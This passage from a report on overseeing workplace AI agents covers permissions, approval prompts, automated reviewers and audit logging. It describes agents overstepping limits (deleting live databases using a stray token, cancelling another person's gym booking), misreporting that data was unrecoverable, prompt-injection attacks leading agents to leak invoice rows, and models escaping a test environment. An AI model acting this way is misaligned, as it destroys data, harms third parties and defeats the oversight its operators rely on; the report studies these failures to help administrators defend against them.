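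The provider will usually count as a "processor", which handles the data on the broker's behalf. A processor is liable to the client if it breaches its own duties under the regulation or acts against the controller's lawful instructions. The broker could argue that it told the agent to write to one Mary Byrne and the provider's system wrote to the other. The provider could reply that it ran the agent as the broker had configured it, and that the instruction was ambiguous. Courts may have to decide whether a provider acts against its customer's instructions when its model misinterprets a request.

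Product liability is a less promising route for the client. Under revised EU rules for products put on the market after 8 December 2026, software counts as a product, and its maker can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless. But the rules cover only damage to property, destroyed or corrupted data, and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, so the leak of her medical history would not be enough by itself.

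The broker answers to the client in every case below, but the cause of the error changes who has to answer to the broker.

| What the investigation finds | Who has the most to explain |
|---|---|
| Managers let the agent email medical files without approval | The managers |
| Managers required approval, but the administrator left it off | The administrator |
| The prompt clearly showed the wrong address, and the employee allowed the email | The employee, unless the broker gave her too many prompts to read properly |
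| The administrator had blocked the recipient, but the software ignored the rule | The provider, within the limits of the contract |

To tell these cases apart, the broker needs logs that show which rules were in force, what the prompt displayed and which address the agent chose.

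## Whether permissions confine an agent to what was intended

The broker had given its agent permission to send renewal papers, and the agent used that permission when it emailed a different Mary Byrne from the one the employee meant. Permissions set what an agent is allowed to do, which may differ from what the employee intends. They also don't determine what the agent is able to do, which depends on its model, its tools and any flaws in the systems it reaches.

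In the invoice example, the agent is allowed to edit suppliers' records, and the clerk means it to edit only one of them. A permission confines an agent only where software enforces it. If the accounting software has a flaw that lets any signed-in user approve payments, the agent can approve them too, although no administrator has allowed it and the clerk hasn't asked for it.

An administrator can bring the permissions closer to what the clerk means. She can let the agent change due dates but not bank details, and email only addresses at suppliers' domains. She can't write a rule that picks out the right invoice, because the right one depends on which supplier complained this morning. She also can't list everything the clerk takes for granted, such as that the agent shouldn't promise a payment when the company is short of cash. Software could enforce some of these rules, but only if somebody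 thought of them beforehand.

### Access that employees hold but don't use

An agent that works through an employee's account also gets permissions she no longer needs, such as those for a project two years ago. Oso, which sells software for controlling permissions, tried to measure this surplus with Cyera in its *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026). They examined 3.6 billion permissions held by 2.4 million workers and found that the workers left 96% of them unused over 90 days.

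The 96% figure is not entirely clear, because Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) gives it both as the share of permissions that go unused and as the share of workers who take no action in most applications over 90 days. The other 4% of workers use 17% of the permissions they have in those applications. If everyone held the same number of permissions, these workers would be using less than 1% of the total (0.04 × 0.17 ≈ 0.007), not the 4% that the headline figure implies. Administrators should probably pay more attention to the 83% of permissions that go unused among people who do use an application, since those people are the ones likely to hand their work in it to an agent.

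Ninety days is also so short that a permission to close the annual accounts would count as unused for most of the year. But a worker who reads one document counts as having used her permission to read, however many others she could open. When use was measured by records instead, workers had opened 9% of the sensitive data they could reach. Thirty-one percent of workers could change or delete sensitive data.

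Both companies sell remedies for excess access, and their data comes from organisations that already buy such tools. The study observed people rather than agents. Oso compares them with an agent that reads every available record in seconds, but labels the comparison illustrative. An agent looking for one invoice has no particular reason to open the personnel files. Excess access matters mainly when the agent makes a mistake or someone misleads it, because the agent can then do more harm.

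Many organisations pass employees' access on to agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey report, *More than two-thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human*, found that 31% of organisations let agents operate under human users' identities and 43% used shared service accounts. A shared account can have access as broad as a person's, because it may hold all the permissions that five different programs need. Oso recommends starting an agent with read access only and using its logs to decide what other access it needs.

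### Permitted steps that add up to a disclosure

Suppose a department head asks an agent to update her team on next year's budget. The agent reads the payroll file, which she is allowed to open. It works out the average salary for each job title and posts the results in the team's channel, where she is allowed to post. The team has only one designer, so everyone now knows what the designer earns. The agent had permission for each step, and none of those permissions would have looked odd to the administrator who approved them.

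In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) call this kind of failure "cumulative" because a reviewer can recognise it only by relating the last step to earlier ones. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into the report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. That request looks permitted on its own, because the agent may send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an unremarkable name.

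Their remedy is a monitor that records what the agent does, without relying on the agent's own description, and tracks where each file came from. If the agent makes a file *f* from files *f*₁ to *f*ₖ, the monitor keeps the ancestry of all of them:

L(*f*) ⊇ L(*f*₁) ∪ … ∪ L(*f*ₖ)

Here L(*f*) is the set of sources behind *f*. The rule is deliberately cautious, because the agent may have read a source without copying anything from it. Before the report goes out, the monitor compares its history with the user's restriction and classes the action as allowed, a violation, or unknown if the records are incomplete.

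Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, with tasks in email, shared documents and purchasing. When nothing blocked them, the two agents carried out unauthorised actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs that contained an attack. When the monitor blocked violations and unknowns, those numbers fell to 6 and 7. Blocking also slightly reduced the number of legitimate tasks completed, from 104 to 100 of 120 for one agent and from 110 to 106 for the other.

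The researchers also disabled parts of the monitor to see which mattered. The full version caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but without its memory of earlier steps it caught only 16. Without the user's restriction, it caught 30 and raised three times as many false alarms. A permission check that looks at each request separately lacks both the memory and the restriction, so it would probably miss most violations of this kind.

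The monitor also needs complete records. When the researchers withheld some of them, it caught 51 of the 80, and blocking every unknown case cut the completion of legitimate tasks to about 77%. Most administrators are closer to having partial records than complete ones, because the mail system, the file store and the agent's own product each record only part of the work.

In a separate experiment, 80 volunteers decided whether to approve agents' requests, half of which broke the user's restriction. Each volunteer made 12 decisions using one of four screens.

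| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

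Most of the improvement came from showing people more information, and the benefit of organising it is uncertain. After adjustment, the last screen was associated with 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals than the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen.

Commercial agents use much larger models, and real users meet attacks far less often than these volunteers did, so a company shouldn't expect the same rates. The user had also stated the restriction that the monitor enforced, whereas the department head never told her agent to keep salaries private, so her instructions give a monitor nothing to enforce. Her company could supply a standing rule that nothing derived from payroll goes to a team channel. If its products can't trace which files derive from payroll,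 it can give one agent payroll access and another permission to post, so that a person has to carry the result between them.

### Settings that leave out some tools

An administrator can also close one route to the internet or to a file and leave another open. The owner of a Claude organisation can limit the internet addresses that Cowork may reach, for example to the company's own website and the tax office's. But Anthropic says that, as of 27 November 2026, those limits do not apply to web search, the tool that fetches web pages, or connectors, including Claude in Chrome. The fetching tool can open only search results and addresses that users have shared. An owner who wants to close these routes has to turn off web search and Claude in Chrome separately, and manage the other connectors through their own settings. Changes to the network limits do not affect sessions that are already running.

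Google's office software had a similar gap. According to Google, as of 13 March 2026 an administrator could turn off Gemini in Drive and Docs, but users could still ask Gemini in Gmail about a spreadsheet they owned. This alone doesn't show users anything they couldn't already open, but it would surprise an administrator who had turned Gemini off in Drive to keep AI away from the files there. Google may have changed this since then. An administrator can check by turning Gemini off in Drive and Docs for a test account, then asking Gemini in Gmail about a spreadsheet that account owns.

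Both providers document these exceptions, so the software is working as described. But an administrator usually wants to protect something specific, such as the payroll file, and each setting controls only one way of reaching it. She could put a harmless document containing an invented word in the payroll folder, then ask for that word through every tool her members have. If any tool returns it, she has found a route she missed.

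### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Prompt injection makes these gaps more dangerous, because an outsider can influence how the agent uses its permissions. A language model receives the clerk's request and the text of a supplier's email together, and it has no completely reliable way to tell which parts to obey. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, compares the technique to social engineering, in which a fraudster talks an employee into breaking the rules. The site describes an attack on users of Cline, an AI coding assistant, that began with a prompt injection. The attack installed OpenClaw with full access on thousands of computers without their owners' consent.

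An ordinary permission check may not detect such an attack, because the agent may request only actions it is allowed to take. Suppose the invoice agent is allowed to read contracts and email suppliers. Text in an invoice could then get it to send one supplier another supplier's contract using only those two permissions.

Providers train their models to resist these instructions and add software that looks for them. Anthropic says the risk in Cowork is still "non-zero" with both in place, but doesn't give a rate that administrators could use for planning. Administrators can also limit what a successful attack would achieve. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode does this by closing off ways for data to leave. If an agent must read mail from strangers, an administrator could remove its access to contracts or have someone check each message it sends.

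### Two deleted databases and a gym class

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, whose product lets people build apps by describing them. The agent deleted his live database during a freeze that was supposed to prevent changes. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). The agent also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he restored it himself.

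Replit's design had given the agent this access. At the time, Replit apps used a single database for development and for live customer data, according to a company announcement quoted by the news aggregator PulseAugur. An agent that could work on the app's data could therefore delete the customers' data too. The freeze was an instruction to the agent not to make changes, and evidently no software enforced it.

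Separate development and live databases would have prevented the loss, but Replit introduced them only afterwards, as Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports. By July 2026, Replit connected the agent's sessions to the development database. The agent could still read live data through a copy it could not change, according to Replit's *Development and production*.

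On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's live data using a credential that nobody had meant to give it. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes how the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, encountered mismatched credentials while working in a test environment. It searched for an API token, a string of characters that lets a program use an online service, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the database, and deleted the data in nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect vehicles from car-rental firms that used PocketOS, and the firms had no record of their bookings.

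The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but neither these instructions nor those given to Replit's agent prevented a deletion. When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it listed the rules it had broken. Replit's agent had similarly told Lemkin that it panicked. Such replies are poor evidence of why an agent acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation for almost anything in its record.

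Crane and Railway disagree about whether a token's permissions could be limited. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. He concedes that the token creation process did not make this choice obvious, and PocketOS ended up with the broadest kind of token.

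Both may be partly right. A token limited to the test environment should not have been able to delete the live database. But PocketOS had made this token to manage domains, probably for its live service, and none of the limits Abdelwahab lists would let a token manage domains without also letting it delete storage. PocketOS gave the agent access by leaving the token where the agent could find it, and Railway determined how much the token could do.

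A delay would have made the deletion reversible even with the broad token. Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a storage deletion, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour window for the API on 1 May. Crane first restored a three-month-old backup, and Railway later recovered the rest of the data.

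The gym case involved a personal agent. Andrew, who works for an Australian AI company, had set up OpenClaw and asked it to book his classes, and it found that it could book them far further ahead than the gym allowed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*. He then asked whether there was a way to move up the waiting list for a class. The agent discovered that the booking software let any user cancel anyone's reservation, tried this on the person at the top of the list, and told Andrew he had moved from fourth to third. He asked it to put the other person back, but it could not.

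Andrew had let the agent book on his behalf, but nobody had given it authority over other people's places. The booking software should have checked that members were cancelling only their own reservations, and only its developer could add that check. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) calls this behaviour "specification gaming", which means achieving the stated goal through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user intended. It advises people to review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those that may affect other users.

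Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* suggests that Andrew could not have been much more careful, since few people would think to tell an agent not to hack anything when asking it to book a gym class. He could have required approval before every change, but that would have helped only if the approval prompt had made clear that the reservation belonged to someone else.

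The case also matters for tasks that seem safe enough to enable first, such as booking meeting rooms, which is much the same work as Andrew's agent does. A booking agent is low-risk only if the software stops it from cancelling colleagues' meetings, or at least lets colleagues restore them. An administrator can test whether the software blocks such cancellations by creating a meeting under a test account and trying to cancel it from the agent's account.

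### How much depends on the model

In each of these cases, the agent did something it was technically able to do, and a different model might not have done it. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) groups the gym case with a series of disclosures about agents that used hacking, deception and other unauthorised tactics in controlled tests.

A more capable model may also find ways around restrictions that a weaker one would miss. For example, the OpenAI models that entered Hugging Face's systems got out of their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. An administrator can't write a rule about a flaw that nobody has found yet, so what an agent does when it finds one depends largely on its model.

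A pilot therefore tests a particular model as well as the administrator's settings. If members later switch the agent to a new model, its permissions stay the same, but it may be more or less likely to look for ways around an obstacle. An administrator should repeat at least the riskier tests before allowing the new model.

### How far narrow permissions cap the damage

Defenders of permissions can accept all this and still argue that a narrow permission limits the harm, whatever the model does. An agent that cannot change the live database cannot delete it, even if it misunderstands every instruction. The three incidents mostly support this argument.

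| Incident | Restriction that would have prevented the harm | Who could have provided it | What the agent could still have damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The agent can change only the development database | Replit | Development data and the app's code |
| PocketOS | The token can manage domains but not delete storage | Railway | The web addresses customers use |
| Gym booking | Members can cancel only their own reservations | The booking software's developer | Andrew's own bookings |

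In all three cases, the restriction would have let the agent do the work its user wanted, and it would have held however the agent interpreted its instructions. If the software can enforce a rule, an administrator should set the rule there rather than rely on instructing the agent to follow it.

However, a company other than the agent's user controlled each restriction in the table. PocketOS could have kept the token off the developer's machine, but it could not add a missing kind of permission to Railway's software. An administrator has the same problem when a system offers only broad access. She can ask its supplier for narrower permissions, or leave the system unconnected until they exist. If she connects it anyway, she needs backups that the agent cannot delete.

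Narrow permissions help less against mistakes the agent can make with the permissions its task requires. The broker's agent needs permission to email clients because it sends them their renewal papers. Suppose 60 of the broker's 5,000 clients are due for renewal this week. If the agent can open only those 60 files, an error or an attack can expose at most 60 people's records. But if two of the 60 are named Mary Byrne, the agent can still send one of them the other's medical history. To prevent that, before the email is sent, software would have to compare the client number on the papers with the recipient's, or an employee would have to check the papers.

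## Whether approval by users amounts to oversight

The broker in Dublin could have an employee check each client's papers before the agent sends them. This is easy to arrange, since an agent can ask for approval before every email, and the administrator might describe it to her managers as human oversight. But she won't see the requests herself. An employee answers them in the middle of other work, and whoever built the agent may have decided which actions require approval.

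### Who decides when an agent asks

As of 22 November 2026, a ChatGPT workspace agent asked for approval before every write action in a connected app unless its builder had changed the setting, according to OpenAI. For some apps, the builder can choose "Never ask" or a custom setting that requires approval only for particular actions. For example, a head of accounts could let her invoice agent correct due dates without approval but make it ask before emailing a supplier. Administrators can't override the builder's choice with the workspace-wide approval setting, but they can turn off the write action or restrict who may build agents. Before many people start using agents that write to other systems, OpenAI advises administrators to decide how staff will review, approve and reverse the changes.

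In Claude Cowork, the member who gives the agent a task chooses whether to check its actions herself ("Manually approve" mode) or have software check them ("Automatically approve" mode), within limits the owner sets. She can switch modes during a session. As of 27 November 2026, Anthropic allowed the automatic mode by default. On Enterprise plans, most new tasks still started in the manual mode, but tasks in Cowork's side panel in Chrome started in the automatic mode. An owner can remove the automatic mode for everyone.

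A separate Cowork setting covers connectors. By default, members can't permanently approve a connector's write tools and have to approve them again for each task. One approval can cover several actions, so a clerk who allows the email tool while the agent sorts out an invoice may be approving several emails. The rule also applies to tools that only read data, unless the connector labels them as read-only, and most custom connectors don't. Staff at a company with a custom connector to its accounting system may therefore get prompts even when the agent is only looking something up, which can get them used to clicking "allow".

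Anthropic has been moving its customers towards automatic approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August software would by default review actions in new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans. In October Anthropic said it would extend this default to most Claude apps on those plans. Enterprise administrators get an email before the change reaches them. Team administrators who had already set a default for Claude Code keep it, but if they never set one, their staff may no longer approve most of what the agent does.

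An agent may act without asking even when its settings require approval. *How Agents Ask for Permission* describes tests of five commercial agents in May and June 2026. When a tool in Claude was set to "Needs approval", Claude sometimes used it without asking, for example to create an email draft, and the user could prevent this only by blocking the tool. In ChatGPT, agent mode opened Gmail in its remote browser without the approval that an ordinary conversation required. The paper concludes that commercial agents tend to offer either frequent prompts or an automated review that users can barely inspect, and that the prompts create an "appearance" of control. A draft email is harmless, and the providers may have changed this behavior since. But an administrator who has selected "Needs approval" should try a few actions from a test account before telling anyone that a person approves every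 action.

### How people answer the prompts

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about their use of agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permission. About 48% of the 107 said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that careful approval defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

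It is encouraging that respondents said they examined some requests more closely than others. About 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. However, people tend to overstate how careful they are, and Salerno and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts and social media, so the sample may not represent users in general. An accounts clerk, for example, might be worse than a programmer at judging what software is about to do, but better at noticing that a supplier's address looks wrong.

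Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many approve out of habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue", meaning that after enough clicks, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. That is plausible, but the 97% figure doesn't establish it. If one request in 500 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of requests, so a high approval rate is also consistent with careful review.

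An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task with Claude Code, and partway through it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic sells the automated check that it compared with these testers. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and developers would probably protect their own code better. But the stakes were as low at the start of a session as at the end, so low stakes don't easily explain why the testers caught fewer commands as they saw more prompts.

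*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, in which coding agents damaged or leaked files or had a flaw that would let them. In 105 of the reports, a lack of effective user review was part of the cause. Users had let actions go ahead without prompts in 80 of them, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action (a few reports involved both). For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is inside.

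Weaknesses in the software around the model contributed to 218 of the reports and the model's mistakes to 168, so poor review was not the most common cause. The reports also can't be used to measure how much harm approvals prevent, because users who refuse a bad command have little reason to report it. The 31 uninformative prompts are still worth an administrator's attention, because reading them more carefully would not have helped the users.

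### A hundred write actions a day

When users approve some prompts without reading them, harmful actions can get through. Suppose, for illustration, that the accounts department's agent attempts 100 write actions a day, that one in 500 would do harm, and that a clerk is asked to approve each one. She reads one prompt in five, approves the rest unread, and refuses every harmful action she reads. On average, the agent attempts 0.2 harmful actions a day. The clerk stops 0.04 of them and the other 0.16 go through, or about one every six days.

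An employee could read every prompt, but a hundred decisions would then take her about 55 minutes, time her employer bought the agent to save. This assumes about 33 seconds per decision, which is what Hossain and colleagues' volunteers needed with the most effective screen.

Now suppose the agent asks only about the 10 riskiest actions. Two things then matter: the share *h* of the harmful actions that are among those ten, and the share *r* of the prompts that she reads. The number of harmful actions that go through each day is

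0.2 × (1 − *h* × *r*)

| Actions that need approval | Share of harmful actions among them (*h*) | Share of prompts she reads (*r*) | Harmful actions that go through | On average, one every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 100% | 20% | 0.16 a day | 6.3 days |
| The 10 riskiest | 80% | 100% | 0.04 a day | 25 days |
| The 10 riskiest | 80% | 20% | 0.168 a day | 6.0 days |
| 10 chosen at random | 10% | 100% | 0.18 a day | 5.6 days |

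The shorter list of ten prompts cuts the harm by three quarters if the prompts are well chosen and she reads them all. If she still reads only one prompt in five, she is slightly worse off than before. If she reads all ten, the change is worth making only if they cover more than a fifth of the harmful actions. That should be easy to achieve if they include every change to a supplier's bank details and every email to a new address.

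The sum counts all harmful actions equally, so it probably understates the benefit of the shorter approval list. The actions that no longer need approval are mostly ones the company can reverse, so a mistake among them does less harm. But some mistakes will look ordinary however anyone ranks them, such as correcting the due date on the wrong invoice, which looks exactly like correcting it on the right one.

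### When users write the rules in advance

A user could also settle some questions before the agent starts instead of answering them one at a time. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, from morning email to an airport trip. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

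Users in one group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. Before the day began, users in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | User decides every action | Model reviews first | User writes rules |
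|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest excess actions, mainly because they decided little in advance, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent then asked about an excess action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything. The reason for that difference can't be determined from the experiment. All three groups felt about equally in control, so an administrator who surveys staff on how in control they feel will learn little about how much control they have over their agents.

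The second group's result casts more doubt on the idea that fewer and better prompts will be enough. The model did the best it could by referring all seven excess actions to the users, but the users approved 46% of them.

Some of those approvals may have been sensible. An excess action is one the user hadn't asked for, but someone offered $12 travel insurance may decide she wants it. Nobody in the experiment had real money or messages at stake. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, though leaving them out gave a similar result. The gap between the rule-writers and the group with the model was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

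Yan's first group blocked 60% of the excess actions, while Anthropic's testers refused under 14% of the dangerous commands. The tasks and the people differed, so the gap may have several causes. One is probably how often bad requests appeared, since Yan's participants saw 7 in 18, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw only one among many routine prompts. An office with a decent agent is more like Anthropic's test, so its staff will probably catch bad requests at a rate closer to the lower figure.

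Yan's experiment also suggests that "ask" is a poor compromise when nobody needs the action. None of that day's tasks required the agent to read private information, so "never" would have blocked those actions without interfering with any of them, but only 10 of the 35 rule-writers chose it. They didn't know in advance what the day's tasks would be, but an administrator often does. If the invoice agent has no reason to open personnel files, she can block access to them so that the agent doesn't have to ask the clerk.

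### Approving a plan or the finished work

Users seem to take plans more seriously than single actions. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. A plan is also easier for a clerk to judge. She can read "Find the invoice, correct the due date and tell the supplier when we will pay" in a few seconds, and she may then think to ask whether the company has the cash.

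But a user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, so the 39% doesn't show that people who approve plans catch more harmful actions. A user who approves a plan also gives up her say over whatever it leaves open, which here includes the choice of invoice and the wording of the email. It may be better for the agent to stop for confirmation at a few points along the way. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming at intermediate stages to a single confirmation at the end.

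Zhong and colleagues propose that users approve the results instead. Their software, YoloFS, holds an agent's file changes aside until the user accepts them. The user can see which files the agent changed, added or deleted, rather than having to guess a command's effect from its text. Zhong and colleagues gave agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the changes were still held aside, so the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and users had to step in less.

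With this arrangement the user can't object before the agent acts, but she loses little because nothing is final until she agrees. A disclosure can't be undone, however, so YoloFS still asks before the agent reads a sensitive file, and an email to a supplier would also need approval in advance. YoloFS is a research system for coding agents on Linux, so it won't help the accounts department yet. Invoice software could follow the same principle by keeping the agent's entries as drafts until the clerk has looked through the day's list. But if the list has a hundred entries, she may skim it as she skimmed the prompts.

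### Letting a second model approve

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then tries another way or prompts the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to prompting for approval. Anthropic describes a case in its own offices where an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the check blocked it.

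The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the paid testers saw, or 89%. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it let through. Adding a tired human reviewer after the check would therefore have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, so an organisation can't assume that two imperfect reviewers will catch each other's misses.

Anthropic also asked an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves. The test offers better evidence for automated review in OpenAI's Codex, where 19% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol when it had full access and 5.8% succeeded when an automated reviewer checked its actions.

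Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports a less favourable earlier evaluation by Anthropic, in which the check missed 17% of real cases where the agent had overstepped and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is hard to interpret because users chose the mode themselves, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

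Nearly all of this evidence is about computer commands, where the danger is often visible in the command. Office work often carries risks that can't be seen in the action itself. A checking model might flag an email that sends medical papers to an outside address, but sending such papers to clients is part of the broker's job, and nothing in the email shows that it is going to the wrong Mary Byrne. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that even a highly capable model can't settle such cases when only the user knows the necessary facts. They add that hidden instructions that fool the agent might also fool the checking model.

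Wang and colleagues also examined 21 agent products in April 2026. Fifteen asked people to approve actions during a task, and none relied on a model alone to judge whether an action matched what the user wanted. They took this as a sign that the companies had learned from experience to trust people more. That argument is weaker now that Anthropic has made a model the usual reviewer in Claude Code, but their point about missing facts doesn't depend on it.

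When a model approves an agent's actions, the user no longer sees the ones it allows, and she may not be able to keep the decisions about some tools for herself. In early June 2026, for example, Codex's automated review covered either every tool in a session or none. An administrator can recover part of this control if the product lets her require a person's approval for a few specific actions and leave the rest to software. Human approval is worth requiring for actions where an employee knows something the model doesn't, such as which client a document is for.

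### What an administrator can count as oversight

Approval counts as oversight of a particular kind of action if the user can recognise a mistake from what the prompt shows, has time to look, and refuses bad requests. A clerk who approves six emails to suppliers a day, with each prompt showing the address, the amount and the payment date, is probably overseeing them. If the same clerk gets a hundred prompts a day, she probably isn't, even though the log records her approval of each one.

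If a builder has chosen "Never ask", or a model approves the actions, the organisation is relying on software and on a decision someone made beforehand. For many routine actions, this may well be safer than a clerk who clicks through prompts. But the administrator shouldn't report it as human oversight, especially for a high-risk use where the law requires people to oversee the system effectively.

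She can find out which of these situations she has. Cowork, for example, can send records of people's approval decisions to the organisation's monitoring tools, according to Anthropic. From these she could see how many prompts each person gets a day and, if the records include times, how long people take to answer. A clerk who approves most emails within a second isn't reading them. The share of requests that people refuse is less useful, because nearly all requests are harmless.

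She would learn more from a direct test. She could have the agent occasionally ask staff to approve sending an invoice to a plausible but wrong address that she controls, and count how often they refuse. Some of these requests should come late in a busy day, since Anthropic's testers did worst after many prompts. She should tell staff beforehand that such tests happen. Knowing this may make them more alert than usual, so a high refusal rate would be only mildly reassuring, but a low one would be strong evidence that their approval is a weak check.

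If staff approve most of the test requests, reminding them again to be careful probably won't change much. The administrator can remove prompts for actions that are easy to reverse, ask for the remaining prompts to include the missing details, or have the agent save its emails as drafts. If none of that works, she should switch off the agent's permission to send emails.

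## Whether administrators can see and stop an agent in time

If staff approve most requests without reading them, the organisation has to catch mistakes after the agent has made them. Suppose the invoice agent reads 03/04 on a British supplier's invoice as 4 March instead of 3 April. It concludes that due dates throughout the accounting system are a month off and starts changing them, one record every ten seconds.

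The administrator will want to find out afterwards which records the agent changed. She would rather notice the changes as the agent makes them and stop it before it reaches the end of the list. An organisation can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a complete log shows everything the agent did over the weekend, but if nobody opens it until Monday, the agent has already finished.

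### Which features help with which job

Anthropic's audit logs are mainly useful for working out what happened after the fact. According to Anthropic's *Access audit logs*, an owner can export the past 180 days of logs, though the export may take a while to arrive. It identifies chats and projects only by reference codes and omits their titles and content.

A customer's own software can use the Compliance API to retrieve records from Anthropic, including transcripts of what people asked Claude to do and which tools it used. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* says new sessions typically appear within minutes. The customer's software has to request them repeatedly, and it can only read these records, so it can't use them to stop a session.

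OpenTelemetry is a common standard for sending records of a program's activity to monitoring tools. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes a real-time stream of events from Cowork, which covers each tool Claude uses and whether the user approved the action. Cowork sends these events only after an administrator sets up a destination. The organisation's security software can then raise alerts, but Nightfall's *Claude Cowork (OpenTelemetry)* calls the stream "monitor-only". Nightfall sells data-protection software and would presumably prefer to block actions too.

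| Feature | Reconstructing | Noticing | Halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's audit log export | Partly, without the content of chats | No | No |
| Anthropic's Compliance API | Yes, with transcripts | Typically within minutes, if software keeps checking | No |
| Cowork's OpenTelemetry stream | Partly, unless the organisation also collects content | Yes, if someone sets up alerts | No |
| OpenAI's compliance logs | Yes | Nearly always within 30 minutes, if software keeps checking | No |
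| OpenAI's controls for suspending or deleting an agent | No | No | Yes |

### The gap in Claude Cowork's records

For part of 2026, organisations could monitor their employees' chats with Claude more easily than the work employees gave to its agent, Cowork. As of 31 March, Cowork's activity did not appear in audit logs, the Compliance API or data exports, according to Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. Owners could monitor some of it through OpenTelemetry, but Anthropic said this didn't replace audit logging. It told organisations that needed an audit trail not to enable Cowork for regulated work.

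In August, Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced that Enterprise customers could retrieve Cowork sessions, in beta. Each record contains the prompts, responses, tool call content, timestamps and the user's verified identity. Anthropic's claim that this "closes a gap" is fair for new sessions, but for work on employees' own computers, the API leaves out any session that ended before Anthropic began recording for that organisation. A company that discovers in October that Cowork damaged its accounts in April may have to look for the session history on the employee's laptop.

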